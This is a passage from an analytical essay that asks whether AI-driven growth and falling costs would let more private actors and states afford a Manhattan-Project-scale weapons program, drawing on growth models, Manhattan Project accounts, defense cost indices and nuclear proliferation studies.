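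Most economists expect far less, including many who accept that AI will improve quickly. Their main reason is that production depends on "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else until someone automates them. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this effect. If machines do some tasks in unlimited quantity and people still have to do a fraction f of all tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/f², assuming a plausible value for how poorly one task substitutes for another. Automating a tenth of all tasks then raises output by 23%, automating half raises it fourfold, and automating nine-tenths raises it a hundredfold.

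Nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so optimists and skeptics can use the same formula and disagree only about how soon f gets small. Even a hundredfold rise averages less than 30% a year if it takes more than about seventeen and a half years. Assuming unlimited quantity is also generous, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

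Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the fullest skeptical case in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper that fits a model of this kind to the history of the American economy. They find that at individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people, so moving tasks from people to machines raises growth. According to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), they attribute about half of past growth to automation and think that AI may deliver explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040.

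In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth depends heavily on how fast automation spreads. In the fastest scenario, it reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

Weak links could also cause the dangers of AI to arrive before its benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. For example, a bad actor could use a superhuman programmer to hack a virology lab. If he is right, the price of some destructive projects could fall years before anyone's income rises much, and the argument would rest mainly on the second premise.

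Most experts surveyed expect growth close to the skeptics' estimates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for American growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

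The economists mentioned slow adoption, aging populations, shortages of chips and power, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Slow adoption alone seems a weak explanation, since the machines in the scenario arrive twenty years before 2050. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would come, so even rapid progress on benchmarks would not settle how much AI would raise growth.

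In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times under two assumptions. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", it can replace them and copy itself, and investment in computing hardware adds workers, as in the model above. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was smaller, at 2.6 points, because growth explodes in some runs and raises the average. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but growing 2.6 points faster for twenty years would make it only about 1.7 times as large.

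Sytsma built Agent World as an upper bound, with machines that substitute perfectly for people and no failures of safety or control, yet his average result is far below 30%. The most important variable was the number of AI workers that a unit of computing hardware can support. He let it vary a thousandfold because nobody knows the true number. He also left out explicit energy limits, and including them would lower the extreme results.

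The table shows how much budgets would rise over twenty years if they kept pace with each rate of growth.

| Case | Growth per year | Budgets after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tool World, average (Sytsma) | 2.0% | 1.5 times |
| Median survey forecast (Karger and colleagues) | 2.5% | 1.6 times |
| Rapid AI, median economist in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 3.5% | 2.0 times |
| Agent World, median (Sytsma) | 4.6% | 2.5 times |
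| Agent World, average (Sytsma) | 5.8% | 3.1 times |
| Rapid AI, top of economists' range (Forecasting Research Institute) | 7.0% | 3.9 times |
| Fastest scenario for 2040 (Jones and Tonetti) | 13% | 12 times |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 190 times |

A firm with $10 billion would need its budget to quadruple to pay for a $40 billion program, assuming the program's price stays the same. At 7% growth, its budget would fall just short of that after twenty years. A group with $100 million would need a 400-fold increase, and even explosive growth would give it less than half of the $40 billion in that time. If the economists are roughly right, growth is a minor part of the argument over the next two decades.

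### Whether AI progress would feed itself

The higher forecasts usually assume that AI speeds up AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in other research sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, where the growth rate becomes infinite. The simulation combines a technological feedback loop, in which advances in one research field help others, with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research.

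Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether the software loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the progress in algorithms that a given increase in research effort brings, which they set at 1 because both appear to have tripled every year;
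- the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks;
- the increase in research effort from one more point on that index.

The last quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

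Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. A gain of roughly tenfold would have been needed to meet the threshold.

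This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they observe. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. They expect the 9% to rise as models improve and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

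*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI progress with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use. Progress amplifies itself only if the number exceeds 1. Below that level, a field can still advance quickly if people keep adding money and computing power. Fast progress therefore does not show that AI progress is amplifying itself. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

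Even a closed loop might not raise many budgets. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with tasks such as improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could take off while broad ones lag behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more optimistic view of how gains in research would spread to the rest of the economy. It argues that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human effort, and compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If a normal century brings 2% growth a year, compressing it this way would mean about 22% a year for the decade, which is still short of explosive growth.

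Governments could also slow AI-driven growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth for good, because countries would gain too much by defecting. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers at home, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against confidence in that number. Their estimate is compatible with the modest forecasts for 2050, because explosive growth could come after that date.

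### Who reaches the threshold first

If all budgets grew at the same rate, actors would become able to afford a state-scale weapons program in order of their present wealth, starting with large firms and the richest individuals. Unless growth was explosive, society would have decades to notice that firms could afford one before small groups could.

Shulman's equal division of sunlight would give everyone the same amount instead of the same rate of growth, so no individual would reach the threshold before any other. The number of people able to pay for a program would jump from almost none to billions at about the same time, which would make it very hard to deny the fourth premise, that at least one of them would try.

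The models suggest a more unequal outcome. If machines can do all the work, most income goes to whoever owns them. Trammell and Korinek find that labor's share of output would fall sharply, while wages might rise or fall. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. In that case, people who live on wages, and groups that depend on their contributions, would become less able to afford a state-scale weapons program even as the economy boomed.

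The median survey respondent expected a milder version of this, in which the richest 10% of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth in 2050 under the rapid scenario, up from the 71.2% that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives for 2025. If total wealth grew by 3.5% a year, the top tenth's wealth would grow by about 4% a year and everyone else's by about 2%. Most of the top tenth would still have far less than $40 billion. The first private actors to reach that threshold would be firms and a few very large shareholders, who are easier to monitor than a scattered population and have more to lose.

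Redistribution would therefore protect people from destitution, but if growth were fast enough, it would also increase the number who could pay for a dangerous program. A universal basic income on today's scale would not have this second effect, because it would be far too small to pay for such a program. Of the economists surveyed, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, as did 47.9% of the public.

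The gains could also go mostly to a few countries. Shulman expects countries that hold back from an industrial explosion to face rivals whose economies become 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as large as theirs. A small state that could spend $1 billion on a $40 billion program could afford all of it in about 14 years if its budget grew by 30% a year, but only after about 186 years at 2%. Growth confined to the leaders would mostly enrich governments that could already pay for a Manhattan Project, so few new actors would become able to afford one. The countries left behind could still benefit from cheaper equipment if the leaders sold it to them.

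## Which costs of a weapons program would fall

If growth stays as modest as most economists expect, the argument depends mainly on premise 2, the claim that a program's price falls. That price includes the costs of the skilled labor of scientists and engineers, the manual labor of building and running the sites, the plant and the energy it uses, inputs that are scarce or that governments control, and secrecy. AI would cut some of these costs much more than others.

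### The five costs in the Manhattan Project's accounts

No published account of the Manhattan Project divides its spending this way. The official history separates only "plant" from "operations" and defines neither. Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and large one-time purchases, and that operations means daily expenses such as wages and electricity. If so, skilled labor was a small share of spending. Half of Los Alamos's $74 million went to plant, as did 91% of the money for other research and development. Running the laboratories therefore cost about $43 million, or 2.3% of the project's spending through 1945. An AI that designed the weapon for free would have saved about that much, plus whatever the plants' builders paid their own engineers, which the accounts do not show.

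Manual labor is the largest unknown. The plant figures include the wages of the construction workers and of everyone who made the steel, pipe and cable bought for the sites.

The project's Oak Ridge site used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States, according to records that Cameron Reed found and Wellerstein cites. Wellerstein thinks the popular figure of a seventh is far too high.

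Raw materials took 5% of the money, but a market price can be a poor guide to what an input costs a particular buyer. In 1941 nobody had a gram of plutonium to sell, so, as a reader of Wellerstein's article remarked, all the world's central banks together could not have bought one. Government controls can put a private builder in much the same position today, unable to buy an item at any price even though it may be cheap to make.

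The accounts don't list the cost of secrecy separately either. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, secrecy required remote sites and subterfuge in obtaining workers and supplies. AI could lower this cost, because a builder who used machines instead of most workers would have fewer people to house and keep quiet. Cheaper monitoring would raise it again by making a program harder to hide.

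### A program that needs a fixed number of human hours

If a program needs a certain number of hours of human work that no machine can do, growth makes the program more expensive. The economist William Baumol explained why with a simple two-sector model.

In the model of Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, an hour of work in the stagnant sector always yields a units of output. In the progressive sector it yields b·e^(rt) units, where r is the rate at which productivity grows and t is time in years. Workers can move between the sectors, so both must pay the same wage, W·e^(rt), which rises with productivity in the progressive sector. Dividing the wage by output per hour gives the cost of one unit:

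- progressive sector: W/b, which stays constant;
- stagnant sector: W·e^(rt)/a, which rises without limit.

The second cost divided by the first is b·e^(rt)/a. The wage cancels out, so the stagnant sector becomes relatively more expensive whatever happens to wages. Baumol's example is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half person-hours to perform in any century. Historical data support this prediction, known as the Baumol effect. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) found that technologically stagnant American industries had rising relative prices and falling relative output between 1948 and 2001.

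Now let a program need H hours of work at a wage w, so that its price is wH. A person who saves the pay from n hours has a budget of wn. The relative cost is

C/B = wH / wn = H/n

Here too, rising wages do not change the ratio of a program's labor cost to what one worker can save. Suppose a program needs 400 million hours of work, about what 100,000 people do in two years. Someone who saves a fifth of their pay over a forty-year career saves the pay from about 16,000 hours. At the same hourly wage, the program's labor costs 25,000 times what that person saves, and it would still do so if wages rose a hundredfold.

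For people and firms that live on capital, by contrast, the relative cost of human hours falls whenever their budgets grow faster than wages. If a firm with $10 billion grows by 5% a year while wages grow by 2%, it can pay for a program that now costs $40 billion, all of it for human hours, after about 48 years. If AI made capital owners rich and pushed wages down, as some of the growth models allow, human hours would become cheap for the owners but no more affordable than before for everyone else.

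Baumol's own way of sorting activities suggests that a weapons program fits this limiting case poorly. He distinguishes activities in which labor is the product from those in which it is only a means of making the product. A concert consists of the players' work, but someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours went into it. The buyer of a weapon doesn't care either. Because the product doesn't require a fixed number of hours, engineers can reduce them, as they have in most manufacturing. The limiting case describes only the parts of the work that machines cannot yet do.

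### What happens when machines supply the hours

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their historical rates, 87% of the productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened. The price of a weapons program would fall little if machines only got better at tasks they already do.

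For research and design, the limit is the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that a fixed number of people could produce with unlimited computing power. Turned around, it gives the human hours that one unit of research still needs, as a fraction of the original hours:

f^(1/(1−σ))

Here f is the share of tasks that people must still do, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With a σ of 0.5, this is Erdil and Besiroglu's weak-link formula again, and if people keep a tenth of the tasks, the hours fall to 1% of their original level. If the tasks cannot replace each other, σ is 0 and the hours fall only to 10%. In both cases, nearly all the remaining cost is human work, so it then rises with wages.

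Manual work may take longer to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people, such as walking over rough ground or handling an unfamiliar object, are often hard for machines. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), if the world's computing power stays finite, people can keep physical jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. The second condition is very demanding, which suggests that the human work in construction could eventually be automated with enough time and money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that robots will take over such work, but gradually at first, because people will have to help build the first capable general-purpose machines.

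A mixed case shows how much the rest of the price matters. Suppose that a program costs $40 billion, that AI cuts the cost of all its labor to 1% of the present level, and that the other costs do not change. If labor is 60% of the price, the new price is

$40 billion × (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40) = $16.2 billion

Even free labor would lower the price only to $16 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other labor shares and shows how many years a group with $100 million would have to wait to afford the program if its budget grew by 2% a year and the price did not change again.

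| Labor's share of the price | New price | Group's wait |
|---|---|---|
| No change in labor cost | $40 billion | 303 years |
| 30% | $28.1 billion | 285 years |
| 60% | $16.2 billion | 257 years |
| 90% | $4.4 billion | 191 years |
| 99% | $0.8 billion | 105 years |

If labor is 60% of the program's cost, making it nearly free cuts the total by a factor of about 2.5. The wait for the firm with $10 billion falls from 70 years to about 24, but the group's three-century wait shortens by only 46 years. By the Pareto count, the number of actors able to pay rises between 2.5-fold and 3.9-fold. The price falls enough to greatly change who can afford a program only when labor is nearly all of the cost.

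This calculation is weakest in assuming that the other costs stay fixed. Much of what a builder pays for plant covers the suppliers' labor. The journalist Sandra Erwin, reporting on a RAND study of military aircraft prices, writes that labor's share of those prices fell steadily as manufacturers outsourced more work. The manufacturers then paid for that work in the price of parts. If AI and robots also cut labor costs at steelworks, mines and power stations, the cost floor drops too. It would then consist of land, ore and energy, and of whatever governments refuse to sell.

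The minimum cost of a weapons program is therefore hardest to lower in the early years of automation, when machines can do the intellectual work but people still do most of the building.

### Weapons limited by expertise and weapons limited by plant

The mixed case implies that the same AI could greatly reduce the cost of one weapon and barely change the cost of another. According to the online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*, most of the cost of some weapons is technical knowledge, which AI could supply, and the remaining equipment is cheap. For others, most of the cost is physical materials and industrial plant, which would still have to be paid for if the advice were free. The essay puts nuclear weapons in the second group, which agrees with the Manhattan Project's accounts.

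An expertise-limited program belongs in the lower rows of the table. It would also start far below $40 billion because it needs little industrial plant, so its minimum cost could be within a small group's budget. A material-limited program belongs in the upper rows, and its builder would still face most of the original cost even if the knowledge were free.

The essay calls the physical costs of nuclear weapons "irreducible", which is too strong. Buildings and equipment also get cheaper when machines make them, though later than knowledge does. The claim about expertise needs qualifying too, because cheap advice can replace skilled labor only if a novice can act on it, and part of the skill is tacit knowledge acquired by practice. So the labor that AI replaces may be the part that was easiest to hire.

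### What a follower saves

Knowledge can also lower the price of a plant-heavy program, because a builder who knows which plants are unnecessary can leave them out. An early estimate of this saving is a prediction by the strategist Bernard Brodie in "War in the Atomic Age", his chapter of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). The prediction already appears in the preliminary draft of February 15, 1946, six months after Hiroshima.

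Brodie thought it "fairly safe to say" that another country, using only the information in the Smyth Report, the US government's August 1945 account of the project, could match American production at less than half the cost, even at American prices. He reasoned that the Americans had built at inflated wartime prices, had always put saving time ahead of saving money, and had pursued five production processes at once, where a follower could choose one. He also mocked the idea that a great nation would need twenty or thirty years to repeat what had taken the United States two and a half, and the Soviet test of 1949 proved him right about the timing.

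The figure of one half looks reasonable given the project's accounts. The three most expensive production plants took 27%, 25% and 21% of its spending through 1945. A follower that built only one of them and matched American spending on everything else would have spent between 48% and 54% of the American total. Lower peacetime prices and fewer failed experiments would reduce the cost further. The calculation assumes that any one of the plants could have replaced the other two, which is only roughly true.

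Brodie may have expected too much of the Smyth Report. Wellerstein argues that it focused on physics because that was the least secret part. It left out what he calls the really hard stuff, including the engineering know-how. A country that started later could learn from the report that a bomb was possible and roughly which methods had worked, but it still had to work out how to build one.

Halving the price is also a one-time gain. At 2% growth, it lets an actor afford the program 35 years sooner if the price is otherwise steady, or five and a half years sooner if the price is already falling 10% a year. AI might provide a second one-time reduction by predicting which approaches will fail before anyone pays to try them. In a program that spends heavily on industrial plants, this could lower the price more than cheaper scientists would, because the money lost on failed approaches goes into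 building plants.

### Prices that fell

Three technologies that once depended on governments show how far and how fast a price can drop.

Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, an average fall of about 44% a year. If a $40 billion program got cheaper at that rate, a person with $100,000 could pay for it after about 21 years. At 10% a year, it would take 103 years. Most of the drop in sequencing costs came after 2007, when new machines read millions of short fragments at the same time, which took far less labor and material per fragment. The public Human Genome Project had cost roughly $2.7 billion. Celera, a private company, competed with it for about a tenth of that, drawing partly on the public project's data. Later sequencing is also cheaper because each new genome can be checked against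 a reference that somebody else paid for, and Brodie's follower would save money in the same way.

The price of reaching orbit, by contrast, has fallen sharply. A NASA engineer estimated in 2018 that the Space Shuttle carried cargo for about $54,500 a kilogram and SpaceX's Falcon 9 for about $2,700. The average price of a launch had barely changed between 1970 and 2000. SpaceX then cut it by making most of its parts itself, working to fixed-price contracts and later reusing the first stage of its rockets. Much of the Shuttle's cost had been the standing workforce that prepared each flight, so a large part of the saving came from using fewer human hours. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing the first Falcon 9. Under NASA's cost model, developing it through the government's usual purchasing methods would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

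A private firm took over state-scale work at a fraction of the price, but NASA helped pay for the work as an early customer, and an illicit builder would have no such customer.

In roughly today's dollars, the price of solar panels fell about 12% a year, from more than $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to less than 40 cents by 2019. Governments paid for much of the early research and later subsidized buyers, and private manufacturers, increasingly in China, built ever larger factories. The price fell by about a fifth each time the total number of panels ever made doubled.

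That regularity is a learning curve. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) give the traditional formula that defense analysts use:

Y = A·X^b

The cost of unit number X is Y = AX^b, where A is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number that sets how fast costs fall. If the unit cost falls by one-fifth each time the total number of units made doubles, b is about −0.32, so the tenth unit costs 48% as much as the first and the hundredth costs 23%. Ahern and Ritschel add that unit costs fall when a factory raises its annual output, because its large fixed costs are spread over more units.

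Neither effect does much to lower costs for a builder who wants only one weapon and so pays A. The Manhattan Project had made four devices by August 1945, and Brookings estimates their average cost at $5 billion in 1996 dollars. If the price falls by a fifth each time cumulative production doubles, a tenfold price cut takes about ten doublings, which is more than a thousandfold increase in the total ever made. Weapons programs do not reach such volumes, but the industries that supply their computers, sensors and electric power do. A program therefore gains from learning to the extent that it can buy ordinary mass-produced goods.

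The prices of solar panels and space launch have both fallen by close to 10% a year on average, the rate assumed in the earlier table of waiting times, although launch prices stayed flat for decades and fell in one steep drop.

### Aircraft that became dearer

The cost of governments' own weapons mostly rose instead. This matters for any state that wants an arsenal, because warheads are a small part of the expense. Schwartz puts the cost of the American nuclear weapons program at $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars, of which 7% went on developing, testing and building bombs and warheads and 56% on the aircraft, missiles, submarines and other systems to deliver them.

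Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, observed that the cost of a fighter aircraft rose about fourfold every ten years, or roughly 15% a year. He joked that by 2054 the US defense budget would buy a single plane. Later studies found slower increases. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) found that costs had risen faster than the usual measures of inflation for every type of military aircraft, from trainers to bombers. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), a news report on the study, puts the increase at 7% to 12% a year, about twice the rate of inflation. It also reports that the Pentagon bought 300 fighters in 1985 and 66 in 2005, despite rising budgets. A companion study had found that the cost of Navy ships rose 7% to 11% a year.

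Erwin reports that RAND did not accept shrinking orders as the main cause of rising aircraft costs, although they are usually blamed and the production-rate effect makes that explanation plausible. The costs of labor and of most materials and equipment had risen only slightly faster than inflation, with specialty metals and avionics the exceptions. RAND also points to "customer-driven" factors, which the armed services can control, because the air forces were asking for more capability in each aircraft.

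*Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that commercial products that depend on advanced technology have become both better and cheaper, while each improvement in fighter aircraft has come with an enormous increase in price.

The U.S. government's official price index for military aircraft rose only 24% between 1972 and 2024, or 0.4% a year. The series, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross government fixed investment*, went from 82.4 to 102.0, where 2017 equals 100. Consumer prices rose about 7.5-fold over the same period, so by this measure the price of military aircraft relative to them fell to about a sixth of its 1972 level.

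Both results can be right, because they measure different things. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists several reasons officials need price measures. A program office has to know what the next aircraft will cost. The Pentagon's leaders may want to know how much prices would have risen if quality had not improved. The official index is meant to measure this. Suppose that an old fighter cost $20 million and its successor costs $60 million, and that statisticians attribute $38 million of the difference to better engines, radar and other improvements. The price per aircraft has tripled, but the index counts only the remaining $2 million and rises by 10%.

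The quality adjustment probably understates how fast weapons prices have risen. Statisticians generally value an improvement by what it cost to produce, so an expensive feature of little military use still counts as quality. An index that follows each model through its production run also includes the fall in cost as manufacturers gain experience, and may miss part of the price jump when a new model begins. The price of a constant capability has probably risen by more than 0.4% a year but by well under 7%.

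Augustine's trend suits an actor that has to match a rival, and something like the quality-adjusted index suits one that only has to reach a fixed target. The index gives some support to premise 2, since even defense contractors seem to have made a fixed capability cheaper relative to incomes.

Buildings are the exception. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for defense structures rose 46% in eight years, to 146.3 in 2025, while consumer prices rose about 31%. Anyone repeating the Manhattan Project with conventional construction would therefore have seen its largest cost rise faster than consumer prices.

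## Whether money is what keeps others out

Premise 3 is that price is the binding constraint on state-scale weapons programs. Some private actors can already afford such programs, so the simplest way to test the premise is to look at them.

### Private actors who can already pay

Four American companies together spend far more each year than the Manhattan Project cost in total. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is nearly eighteen times the project's cost of $41 billion in today's consumer prices, and two and a half times the $285 billion that the same share of output would come to today. The total has probably grown since. Fortune (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*,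 reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to that amount, and Google's parent company raised its range to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*).

The companies have promised most of that money to data centers, so it isn't available for other uses. But a second Manhattan Project would need only a small part of it. Spread over five years, the project's $41 billion cost would be about 4% of Amazon's yearly plan. The wartime project spent 43% of its total in its peak year, and the same share of $41 billion would be 8% of the plan.

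Some individuals are rich enough too, at least on paper. The Pareto estimate gave about 22 people with $40 billion or more in an average year between 2001 and 2021. Fortunes have grown since then, so probably a few dozen people have that much today, though most of them could not sell that much stock without driving down its price.

Nobody has found a nuclear weapons program run by any of these firms or people. For them, at least, money is not the binding constraint. They face several other obstacles, and their inaction doesn't show which one stops them. American law forbids private persons to make or own a nuclear weapon, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. No legal seller would supply the bomb material. A cloud computing company also has no obvious use for a nuclear weapon. Hiding the plants would be hard, since nuclear technology depends on facilities that outsiders can observe,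 as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

The sample is also too small to show much about willingness. If 30 private actors could pay and each would try with probability p, the chance that none tries is (1 − p)^30, which is 74% if p is 1% and 4% if p is 10%. Seeing no attempts would therefore be good evidence against a p of 10% but almost no evidence against a p of 1%. Actors who can already pay also have more to lose, and are easier to watch, than those who could pay only if the relative cost fell a long way.

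A weaker form of premise 3, in which money is one obstacle among several, would be enough for the growth argument. Let N be the number of actors who can pay and want to try, and q the share of them who get past every other obstacle. The expected number of successes is N × q, which grows as long as q falls by a smaller factor than N rises. If falling relative cost makes N 400 times larger and q stays the same, expected successes also rise 400-fold. If the newcomers are 400 times less likely than the original actors to get past the other obstacles, expected successes only roughly double. The history of weapons programs is therefore relevant mainly as evidence about q.

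### What the statistics of proliferation find

Governments provide better evidence than companies because they make their own laws and several have badly wanted the bomb. Political scientists disagree about which matters more, capability or intention (some call these supply and demand), and Premise 3 belongs on the supply side.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that separates three stages of proliferation: exploring the option of a nuclear weapon, pursuing one and acquiring one. They used a hazard model to estimate how each factor changes the chance that a country moves to the next stage in a given year, and a multinomial logit to estimate how likely a country is to be in each stage, given its circumstances. The level of economic development, the threats a country faced, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy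 were all strongly associated with proliferation.

The link with development seems to favor premise 3, but developed countries have engineers, steelworks, power stations and universities as well as money, and the association does not show which of these mattered.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) analyzed nuclear weapons programs and possession separately. Security concerns and technological capability helped explain which states started programs. Security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped explain which states ended up with weapons. Money may therefore matter more for finishing a weapon than for starting a program, which is consistent with a project overrunning its first estimate fifteenfold.

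Other research examines outside help, which lowers the price of a program without making the recipient richer. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology were an important factor in proliferation, and that states better able to produce weapons were more likely to acquire them, whether their ability came from abroad or from home. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found a similar pattern for ordinary civilian aid. It examined technical cooperation projects run since 1972 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons, as Brown and Kaplow had expected, because such aid makes trying less expensive. This finding is some of the best evidence that a lower price draws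 in more actors, although governments that already wanted a bomb may also have been the most eager to ask for help.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the broader claim that civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. He accepts that an energy program gives a state more technical capacity, but argues that it also makes a parallel weapons program easier for outsiders to detect, and that sanctions do more damage to a state that relies on foreign suppliers. In the terms used above, N rises while q falls.

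The reliability of all these results is doubtful. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023), Solingen and Malnight discuss how the political scientist Mark Bell re-examined 31 variables from this literature. Bell tested whether each variable kept its effect when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether models fitted to some of the cases could predict the rest. He also used random forests, a machine-learning method that can detect complicated combinations of causes. He found no variable that consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

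Solingen and Malnight largely agree with Bell that these studies are weak. Bell cautions, though, that a weak correlation does not prove a variable has no effect. Income, like the other variables, may be poorly measured or may have its effect through something else. Ten acquisitions are very few for testing 31 explanations, and *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a review of the field, also warns that the data may be incomplete, since states hide their programs and have strong reasons to hide the ones that failed.

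Pooling data from the whole nuclear age may also hide changes in what drives proliferation. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, fitted models to a moving window of years and tested how well each predicted other periods. He concluded that the causes of proliferation had shifted over time, so a coefficient estimated mostly from the 1950s and 1960s is a poor guide to what a state could buy today. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested its own model by "back-casting", or predicting each country's past status from that year's data. It found that technical and social factors together predicted Singh and Way's categories better than either did alone, though its researchers conceded that the models were not perfectly calibrated.

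*Bombs and Dollars* (2017), by Joshua Pollack of Arms Control Wonk, lists the economic output of ten states in the year when each first tested a nuclear device or could have done so. In 1990 dollars, the United States produced $1.64 trillion in 1945. Israel produced $16.8 billion in 1967, about a hundredth as much, and North Korea produced $25.3 billion in 2006. Pollack concludes that resources are not the key.

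Adjusted to today's consumer prices, Israel's entire output in 1967 was about $43 billion, close to the cost of the Manhattan Project, and North Korea's in 2006 was about $65 billion. Amazon's capital spending this year is five times Israel's figure and more than three times North Korea's. Repeating the Manhattan Project would have taken about a fifth of Israel's output for five years, so Israel must have spent much less on its own nuclear program. It had French help and could build on what others had already shown to work.

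Pollack's list includes only states that succeeded, so it cannot show how many failed for lack of money. It does show that a poor or tiny state could raise the amount required. If so, many countries without the bomb could afford it, and something other than price explains why they, like Amazon, don't have one.

### Why later projects took longer

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that later nuclear weapons programs were slower and less successful than earlier ones. All seven countries that launched dedicated projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had launched one since 1970, three succeeded, after about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's outcome was open when he wrote. If money and equipment were the main barriers, later programs should have been quicker and more successful, because the world has grown richer and technology has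 spread since 1945.

The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be luck. Leaving Iran out, ten of sixteen projects succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the ten successes had fallen at random, the chance of that would be about 1%. However, the result depends on what counts as a dedicated project. Counting Germany's wartime effort, which never reached the industrial stage, as an eighth early project would raise the chance of a record this lopsided to about 4%.

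Hymans attributes the slowdown to management. A bomb project needs many scientists and technicians who are committed, inventive and willing to cooperate, and they work badly when leaders rule them by fear and greed. The early programs mostly left them enough professional autonomy, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Later programs were more often in states with weak civil services, where politicians interfered in technical decisions and officials learned to avoid blame. Hymans does not think national income was the main difference, because China succeeded despite famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

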